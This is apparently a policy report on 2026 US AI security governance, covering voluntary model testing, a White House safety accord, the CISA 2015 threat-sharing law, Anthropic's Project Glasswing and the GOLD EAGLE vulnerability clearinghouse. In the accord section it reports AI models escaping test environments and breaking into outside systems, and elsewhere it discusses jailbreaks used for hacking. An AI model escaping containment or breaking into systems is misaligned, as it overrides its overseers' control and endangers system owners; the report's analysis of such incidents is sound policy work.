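The government is also a large customer, and Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, expects it to use its buying power. An agency that buys AI could give bidders a better rating if their models had been through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, developed similarly. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and was eventually written into law. Federal contractors could also require their suppliers to take part, which could put pressure on developers that never deal with an agency directly.

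The administration has already used its buying power against Anthropic, though in a different dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business. A court temporarily blocked both measures. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the export controls, but Tillipman notes that other developers had by then seen what could happen to a company that defied the government.

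Sector regulators could add to the pressure. Bank examiners, for example, already look at how banks manage the risks of outside technology suppliers, and could ask whether a bank's AI model had been through the review.

Lawyers also point to liability. Like McDermott, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme with many participants could become the standard of care for everyone else. It adds that companies outside the scheme could face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. Both firms are predicting what courts and customers might do, whereas the government has already used export controls and purchasing bans.

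### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks AI developers to police themselves. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

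1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They should also keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

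The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it added no regulatory requirements, and its reported terms include no penalty for a company that ignores it. The reported terms also include no duty to publish the auditors' findings, which go to the board, so customers and the government may never learn them.

One argument for self-policing is that developers know their own models best and can revise a test or a filter much faster than Congress can revise a law. The aftermath of the Fable case partly supports this. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They proposed to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain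 it. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have had a common way to discuss Amazon's report. Trump's officials also worry that rules would slow American companies. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The main argument against the accord is the companies' recent record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A board committee might have caught this, but under the accord nobody outside the company can make the board act. Outside auditors also depend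 on the developer for access. A company that pays for strict audits and delays a release because of them may lose business to a competitor that does neither.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". In June, Anthropic had asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. The accord acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense.

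### Proposals for mandatory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department before deploying them. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Unlike section 3, the bill would put a civilian department in charge and give the government a clear legal basis for stopping a release. Developers would know the penalty in advance, unlike Anthropic in June. But the programme would need many skilled testers, and delays in testing would hold up products, which a voluntary review cannot do.

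Other proposals would create duties for developers. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

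The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. The new majorities can call hearings and demand documents once they take over in January.

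Passing a law will be harder. Unpassed bills lapse in January, so supporters of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means at least four Republicans. Trump has resisted new safety rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. There is some Republican support. Hawley is sponsoring the bill, and Steve Bannon and other Trump allies called for mandatory testing in May. Democrats have not agreed on their own plan, and some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

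For now, "voluntary" accurately describes section 3 and the accord. It probably also fits developers whose models are well below the level of Mythos, since officials have shown little interest in them. It is misleading for the few companies with the strongest closed models, because Kessler has told them what BIS can do if they don't take part. Taking part also does not guarantee that they can release a model. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the government still forced Fable offline after three days.

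## Which law and which bodies carry threat information to private operators?

American companies share most threat information by choice. The 2015 sharing law removes legal risks that might lead a company's lawyers to advise against it, but leaves most of the sharing to industry groups and government offices. The law has lapsed twice since September 2025 and was due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

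### What the law protects

The law's main permission is in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with other companies or the federal government, regardless of other laws, as long as the company shares them for a cybersecurity purpose and protects classified information.

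Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a flaw, a way of exploiting it, signs that someone is scouting a network, an attacker's remote control of a machine, or the harm an attack did. A defensive measure, such as a filter for a known malicious file, detects, prevents or limits an attack. This second definition excludes anything that damages or breaks into someone else's system without consent, so the law does not protect companies that "hack back".

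The permission covers city-owned water, gas and electricity utilities. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) classes them as private entities, which gives them the same protection from lawsuits as a company. The permission does not cover foreign governments, so an American AI developer that sends a warning straight to Britain's NCSC cannot rely on this law.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It can have someone review the material or use software to filter it. The word "knows" makes this a fairly weak safeguard, because a company does not break the rule by passing on a name it failed to notice.

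In return, the company gets several protections:

- **Lawsuits.** Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the law.
- **Antitrust claims.** Competitors can exchange indicators and help each other deal with an attack without breaking antitrust law.
- **Disclosure requests.** Federal agencies must withhold what they receive from anyone who asks for it under freedom of information laws, and state and local records laws do not reach it either. Sharing a trade secret with the government does not end its legal protection.
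- **Regulators.** Governments cannot use a shared indicator to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, though it can inform new cybersecurity rules.

The protection from lawsuits depends on how the information reaches the government. According to the U.S. Code, the Department of Homeland Security runs the channel for indicators that arrive by email, web form or automatic feed. Exceptions include a company's discussions of a threat with its own federal regulator. A developer that emails an indicator only to the NSA or CAISI may lack this protection, even though those offices test its models. The president can open a second channel at another agency, but not at the Pentagon or the NSA.

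The department must pass indicators on automatically to the Pentagon, the Justice Department and other agencies. These agencies can use the indicators for cybersecurity. They can also use them to respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute crimes such as fraud and espionage, so a company that shares an indicator may be supplying evidence for a criminal case.

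The law does not require anyone to share a warning or act on one. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, it also does not let agencies make a contract or grant depend on sharing. Like the limit in section 3 of Order 14409, this restricts only what officials can do under this law.

### An example: an attack on a bank

Suppose a criminal sends an AI agent to break into a bank. The agent tries stolen passwords until one works, exploits a flaw in the bank's file-transfer software, and copies a folder of loan applications to a rented server. It leaves behind a file containing the criminal's instructions.

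The bank's security team wants to warn others. The server's address, the flaw and the commands that exploited it all count as indicators. A description of what the agent stole also counts, but the team does not need to include the loan applications themselves. The team removes applicants' names but keeps the email address that the criminal used to rent the server, because that address is directly related to the attack.

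The bank then sends the warning to the financial sector's ISAC, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI model's developer. The 2015 law covers sharing with all three. The developer can close the criminal's account, and credit unions that belong to the ISAC can block the server before the agent reaches them. The law does not make a credit union liable for ignoring the warning.

The law protects the bank for sharing the warning but not for the weak security that let the agent in, so loan applicants can still sue it over the break-in. The bank must also still report the theft if another law requires it.

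### Would a model's weights, prompts or test results count?

The definitions do not mention AI, so the answer depends on why a company shares the material.

**Weights** would rarely qualify as an indicator, because an operator does not need billions of numbers to recognise an attack. A fingerprint of the model file would usually be enough to identify a stolen or altered model. But the weights of a small model that detects malicious activity could count as a defensive measure, since the definition includes any "technique" or "other measure" that detects a threat when applied to a computer system.

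**Prompts** are more likely to qualify. The instructions in the bank example show how the criminal carried out the attack, which fits the definition closely. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with hacking might also count as a way of defeating a "security control", because the model's safeguards help protect other people's computers. That argument would not work for a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons. Ordinary customers' prompts would not qualify because they have nothing to do with a threat.

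The law clearly covers only some test results. If a test reveals a flaw in a particular firewall, the flaw is an indicator. A finding that a new model can take over a simulated company network is harder to classify as one, because the law defines a threat as an action that may harm a system, and a model's ability is not an action. Operators might still want to hear about such a finding months before an attack, but a developer that shares it has to rely on other protection, such as a confidentiality agreement.

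Distillation is another doubtful case, because a rival may do it by asking ordinary questions through ordinary accounts. Under the law, breaking a consumer service's terms of use is not, by itself, a cybersecurity threat. Distillation through stolen accounts would fit the definition more easily.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the law's existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call that the law would "absolutely" benefit from definitions for things like distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Even if a court would eventually side with a company, a lawyer who is unsure what the law covers and has to decide within an hour may tell the security team to wait.

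### Two lapses and a deadline in December

Congress set the original law to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Since then it has renewed the law only for months at a time, in bills that fund the government.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The law lapsed as a government shutdown began |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second, shorter lapse, Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 |
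| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 |

The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) that the November extension cleared up doubts about companies' participation in ISACs. Brown (2026) explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that the February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date. That helped companies that kept sharing during the gaps, though they could not have counted on it at the time. Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected even without a retroactive extension.

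Accounts differ on how much damage the 2025 lapse did. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes as part of House's defense* reported that it left federal officials unaware of the full scale of threats to infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the effect on sharing appeared limited. Daniel had not seen "too much change" either, though he has reason to stress the harm because his organisation depends on sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers from starting to share and existing members from sharing more. Such a loss would be hard to measure because there is no record of warnings that companies never sent.

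#### Rand Paul's objection

A long-term renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul wants the renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to a platform's headquarters to threaten the company. The Record instead describes his demand as a ban on any work by CISA against online disinformation.

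Paul objects to how officials dealt with social media companies during the Biden administration, including over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. That objection does not fit the sharing law well. Congress created the agency three years after it passed the law, and the law's definition of a threat already excludes actions that the First Amendment protects. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency, since both are called CISA. But even if the law is not at fault, Paul can benefit from attaching an amendment that might not pass alone to a bill that many people want.

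Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the law to 2035. Neither has got past Paul's committee. Paul will lose the chair in January because the Democrats won in November, but Peters is retiring, so a new chair will have to take up the renewal.

#### The defence bill

Supporters have tried to bypass the committee by adding the renewal to the yearly defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In 2025, negotiators left it out of the final text, MeriTalk reported. In 2026, the House included it as section 1706 and passed the bill by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's draft had no matching section, and most Democrats opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity, mainly the war with Iran.

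On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the leaders of the armed services committees to keep section 1706. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that they included the US Chamber of Commerce and groups representing banks, hospitals, energy companies and water utilities. They argued that defenders have to exchange warnings quickly because AI tools can find and exploit flaws quickly, and that defenders hesitate when they are unsure of their legal position. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups had already told House leaders in July that GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depended on the law.

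Section 1706 would renew the law to 2035, add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. It builds on a bill by Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. An earlier text of that bill, which Garbarino (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, proposed for the previous year's defence bill, gives more detail:

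- It names flaws affecting AI systems as an example of a vulnerability that companies can share.
- It lets companies use AI to remove personal information from indicators.
- It provides one-time classified briefings for people chosen by the owners of AI systems or critical infrastructure.
- It tells the Department of Homeland Security to explain the sharing channel to small and rural operators, many of which have no security staff.

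The 2025 text would settle some doubts about AI flaws, but it doesn't mention distillation or capability test results. Daniel would prefer to renew the current law for a few years and use that time to write better definitions. The associations' ten-year renewal would give companies more certainty, but it would also remove the deadline that might make Congress revisit those questions.

Congress had not renewed the sharing law by 4 December. The day before, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had started the process for a Senate vote on a large bill that would fund the government and might also include the defence bill. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that negotiators were still working on the text and might release it that weekend. Funding talks centred on an extension into late March 2027, according to The Ritz Herald's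 *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. If negotiators followed the past year's pattern, they would extend the sharing law for the same few months. If they left it out of both bills, it would lapse for a third time.

### Industry's own channels

The law lets companies share threat information, but an operator still needs someone to send it warnings. In many sectors, an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) does this. Banks set up the first in 1999, and others serve sectors such as health care, electricity and water. Typically, a member reports an attack, and the centre's analysts check the report, remove the victim's name and warn the other members. Companies are more willing to admit a break-in to their peers than to a regulator.

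The U.S. Code tells agencies to build their own sharing on existing arrangements, including the sector ISACs, "to the greatest extent practicable". But an ISAC helps only organisations that join and have someone to read its warnings, and small operators are the least likely to have the money or the staff. State and local governments have their own centre, the Multi-State ISAC, which long relied on federal money. CISA ended that funding on 30 September 2025, the day the sharing law's original term ran out, and the centre began to charge for membership.

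AI developers exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats to AI systems, and worrying new capabilities. Information about flaws and threats fits the 2015 law fairly well. Information about capabilities raises the same difficulty as test results, and sharing it also brings the developers closer to the limits of the antitrust exemption.

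The law does not permit competitors to fix prices, divide up a market, organise a boycott, or exchange customer lists, costs or "future competitive planning". One developer can tell another that hackers are using a certain jailbreak, but if it adds that its next model will have the same weakness and comes out in March, it has also revealed a business plan. Two developers can warn each other about a suspicious account, but an agreement that neither will serve a particular customer might look like a boycott. A developer can reduce the legal risk by describing the threat and leaving out dates, prices and its own plans.

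Operators aren't part of the Forum's exchange, which is a more basic limit for them. A hospital learns of a dangerous jailbreak only if a developer, an ISAC or the government passes the warning on.

### The government's channels

CISA tried to connect the two groups with its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The agency wrote it after two exercises with AI specialists from companies, federal agencies and other countries. It advises companies on what to report when someone attacks an AI system or finds a flaw in one, and explains what CISA may do with the report, such as comparing it with others and warning other organisations. Everything in the playbook is voluntary. It is separate from the incident-response playbooks that the AI Action Plan later told CISA to revise.

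A playbook's usefulness depends on the staff who answer the reports. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had sent fewer alerts over the past year and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the flaws in the public record. He blamed both changes on cuts to staff and funding. An ISAC with its own analysts can make up for some of that, but a small utility that relied on CISA's free alerts has less information.

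The government also lost its main forum for planning with operators when the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025. The council, created in 2006, was exempt from the federal law that normally requires groups advising the government to announce their meetings and open them to the public, so companies and officials could discuss weaknesses in private. The 2015 law could not fully replace it, because that law protects indicators and defensive measures, while much of what operators and officials discuss is broader, such as which power stations a region most needs to keep running.

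The council's successor is ANCHOR-CI. Its value to operators will depend largely on whether they can speak as freely there as they did in the old council. AI also makes membership harder to settle, because the old council grouped companies by sector, and an AI developer whose model runs in banks, hospitals and power companies does not fit neatly into one sector.

### Does AI need its own centre?

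The AI ISAC that the White House proposed in its Action Plan still had no launch date by December 2026. The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, argues that existing centres should do the work instead. Every sector uses AI, and if a hospital's AI system is attacked, the hospital's own ISAC already knows which equipment has to keep running. A new centre would have to recruit analysts and win its members' trust, while companies would have another fee to pay and more warnings to read. The 2015 law's instruction to use existing arrangements also supports the IT-ISAC's position. The IT-ISAC would lose influence if developers took their information elsewhere, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

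One argument for a new centre is that a flaw in a widely used model concerns every sector at once, and someone has to turn the warning into advice for each of them. Analysts who know about stolen passwords may not be able to tell whether someone has corrupted a model's training data. Developers may also prefer to deal with one specialist centre instead of explaining the same problem to a dozen. The Frontier Model Forum can't easily fill this role because its members are developers, not the organisations that use their models.

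A small specialist team could meet most of these needs if it sent its warnings through the sector ISACs instead of recruiting operators as its own members. The IT-ISAC could host the team. This would avoid a second set of warnings, but it would work only if developers trusted the host with details of unfixed flaws in their models.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has proposed a threat fusion centre, where analysts from different organisations would combine what they know. An ISAC is good at passing on what its members have seen, but it usually lacks access to secret intelligence about who is behind an attack, while an intelligence agency cannot see the prompts on a developer's servers. Bringing the two together could reveal a campaign that neither would recognise alone. However, a water company without security clearances can use the finding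 only if officials agree to declassify enough of it. The classified briefings in Garbarino's text would help a few people at larger operators, but not the engineer who has to install the patch at a rural utility.

Another proposal would make AI a critical infrastructure sector. The United States recognises 16 such sectors, including energy, water and information technology, each with a lead federal agency that is supposed to know the industry and coordinate its protection. Designating AI would give developers and officials a clear point of contact and settle where developers belong in bodies such as ANCHOR-CI. But the boundaries would be awkward, since data centres and cloud services already fall largely under information technology, and a bank that builds its own model would belong to two sectors. Designation alone would also bring no funding and no duty to share information. Garbarino's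 more modest text leaves the list of sectors unchanged and tells officials to get warnings quickly to the owners of "critical infrastructure or artificial intelligence". Developers would then get one of the main benefits of sector status without a formal designation.

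## How do flaws found by AI reach those who can fix them?

Someone who finds a flaw in software usually reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder instead publishes about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. This works as long as maintainers can keep up with the reports. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government each set up a programme to deal with the much larger number of flaws that AI finds.

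### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could look for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

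One of the flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Maintainers patched both before Anthropic described them. For many flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. Anthropic can use the hash later to prove what it knew in April, without having helped attackers in the meantime.

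By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed.

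It gave more detail about open-source software, where it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The table tracks the flaws that the model rated high or critical.

| Stage | Flaws by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model flagged | 6,202 |
| Reviewers checked | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received (estimate) | 530 |
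| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They found few false alarms, but the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. Nobody had checked some of the 530 reports, because certain maintainers asked to see findings straight away.

Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws they knew about. The final share is likely to be higher. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day periods had barely begun, and that it probably missed some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Several told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two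 weeks to patch on average.

Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses Anthropic's publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and did not have to persuade outsiders that the flaws were real.

### A few partners or many?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it had no reliable way to stop people from misusing the model. A request to find a program's flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maker or a criminal, so a filter strict enough to stop the criminal may also block the maker. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that, as far as it knew, no developer had good enough safeguards. It expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months.

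The same day, it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, soon after judging that safeguards were not ready.

Vaibhav Garg, who runs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, objected to letting AI companies decide who gets access. At a panel on 3 June, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), he called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" for widening access. Otherwise, he said, developers might leave out organisations that critical infrastructure depends on. The complaint also applies to the government's early-access scheme, since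 officials have not published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Small operators have the most to lose. Jay Harmon, head of the consultancy BorderHawk, warned that rural and small telecoms companies would face faster attacks, and that modified versions of existing models would be "plenty powerful enough to wreak havoc". But Garg noted that many organisations could not make much use of a frontier model, because they would have to run it, check what it found, decide what mattered and install the repairs. A list of 500 possible flaws might be little help to a rural telephone company with no security staff.

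Such a company may gain more if its suppliers get the model. When the maker of a widely used router fixes a flaw, every customer can install the patch without running any AI. This is a good reason to start with software makers, as Anthropic did. This approach does not help with mistakes operators make in setting up their own networks, or with old equipment whose maker no longer issues patches.

The length of the head start also matters. Amy Robertson, chief engineer for cyber intelligence at MITRE, which does research for the government, said the 30 days in Order 14409 might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to prepare defenders as a whole. The partners have their own time for repairs after those 30 days, and its length depends on when the developer releases the model more widely. Robertson wanted early access to go to organisations that could act on the findings and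 share what they learned.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the same panel that America's adversaries would have the technology within months whatever the United States did.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply to join. Each level includes Claude Mythos 5.1, and existing Glasswing partners move to the level called Specialized Access. Anthropic still decides which applicants to accept.

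### How GOLD EAGLE works

In July, the White House (2026) launched GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse, under Order 14409. It collects reports of flaws found with AI and helps get the important ones fixed. Officials said they would also use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

The programme focuses on open-source software, which is built into many commercial products whose makers often keep no record of it. In 2021, hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the products that contained the flaw.

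#### Intake and duplicates

According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, GOLD EAGLE takes in AI-generated reports in bulk and sends selected ones to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). On VINCE, the person who found the flaw can discuss it with the software's maker and with coordinators before anything becomes public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which alerted suppliers to Copy Fail, has run VINCE since 2020. CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which helped the government build the new intake system.

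CISA also planned to launch its own successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, on 17 September. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use VINCE-NT after 17 November. VINCE-NT is probably the "VINTS" mentioned in some press reports of the launch.

GOLD EAGLE uses AI to find reports that describe the same flaw. Duplicates are common because many people run similar models on the same popular programs. Officials also hope to prevent some duplicates by coordinating who scans what. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris of Luta Security doubted that this would work outside the government, because researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked and reporting straight to maintainers. She thought officials could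 more realistically stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

#### Validation and ranking

Validation means confirming that a reported flaw is real. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. The Glasswing figures support his view, since nine in ten of the reports checked were real flaws. However, reviewers had to check them one at a time, and by late May more than two-thirds of those the model rated as serious were still unchecked.

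Ranking flaws is harder, because the danger of a flaw depends on where people use the software. CISA and CERT/CC use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts flaws into levels of urgency without giving them a numerical score. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in October that he would put a flaw that lets an outsider run code on an internet-facing machine ahead of one in an internal system, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He added that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored".

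A flaw that is safe to ignore today may need attention once a better AI model comes out. Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only make a service unavailable, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. The government can help decide which flaws to fix first because it knows which industries hostile states and criminal gangs are targeting, and software makers often don't.

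#### Repair and distribution

A White House official told reporters that a team of industry and government engineers would help fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official did not say how large the team was. The team could be especially useful for old versions of open-source programs, which the developers may no longer support. Some users write their own patches for these versions, and the clearinghouse could tell other users that the patches exist.

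In July, administrators were still building the system for sharing information about flaws without leaking it. Besides the name of a flaw, operators need to know how to protect equipment they cannot patch. A factory or power station may run custom equipment of this kind and might, for instance, have to cut it off from the internet. Operators also need to know whether they use the faulty software. Gazlay urged agencies to keep an inventory of their systems and to demand that suppliers provide a "software bill of materials", a list of a product's components.

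Sharing findings could benefit small operators most. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that it could "level the playing field" for towns and other operators that cannot find and deal with new flaws by themselves.

The distribution system also has to keep unpatched flaws secret. Moussouris called a central store of them "a juicy target", since a spy who broke into it could learn of flaws in more than a thousand projects without hacking each one. Companies may hesitate to add to the store because of this risk, and because they are unsure how far the 2015 sharing law protects reports sent through a university.

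### Who runs it, and with what money

Trump put the Treasury in charge of GOLD EAGLE, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. He chose the Treasury partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris objected that researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and also had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had no such relationships and wasn't responsible for coordinating repairs. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, since Congress had already given the agency this role.

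Choosing the Software Engineering Institute partly addresses the concern about trust. It is a federally funded research centre that must avoid conflicts of interest and generally cannot compete with private companies, so a software maker can give it sensitive details with less fear of helping a rival. But the Pentagon sponsors the institute, while the Treasury leads the clearinghouse. K&L Gates notes that the institute can work for other agencies only within limits and must fully disclose its affairs to the Pentagon.

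Order 14409 came with no new money, so the White House built GOLD EAGLE with existing government resources. Moussouris warned that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts. Reports could then wait weeks or months for someone to read them, even if the software sorted them quickly.

Several private schemes do similar work to GOLD EAGLE, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Stamos thought these made a government scheme unnecessary. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, saw room for both, with GOLD EAGLE handling flaws that need national coordination. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* reports that CISA also wants the programme to supplement private efforts.

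Officials have published little about results. At the launch, the White House said that GOLD EAGLE had already begun to receive and rank flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration had not named the companies taking part, though Anthropic had said it would take part. CISA described what the software could do in August, and on 28 October Gazlay said that the agency was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. None of these statements includes a count of reports received, flaws confirmed or patches installed. Moussouris had told officials in August that "nobody will ever know if this helped" unless they recorded a starting point.

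### Why the backlog grows

The number of flaws maintainers can patch matters more than how quickly reports are sorted. Suppose a clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports a month. Removing duplicates leaves 400, of which 300 are valid. If maintainers can patch 100 a month, the backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 valid flaws after a year. Clearing it would take two more years, even if no new reports arrived.

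Faster sorting would not change that total, because the maintainers would still patch 100 flaws a month. It would save the analysts time and get reports to maintainers sooner. The next table shows how the invented figures change with the number of reports or patches.

| Change | Valid flaws per month | Patches per month | Unfixed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Twice as many reports | 600 | 100 | 6,000 |
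| Twice as many patches | 300 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Twice as many of both | 600 | 200 | 4,800 |

In the last row, maintainers work twice as fast, yet the backlog is also twice as large.

Ranking flaws cannot shrink the backlog either, but it can make the backlog less dangerous. Suppose that 30 of each month's 300 valid flaws are serious. If the clearinghouse identifies them correctly, maintainers can fix all 30 and still have time for 70 others. If maintainers instead choose at random from each month's new flaws, they will fix about ten serious ones a month, leaving about 240 unfixed after a year. Reducing this danger is the strongest argument for GOLD EAGLE, but it depends on the clearinghouse ranking flaws correctly.

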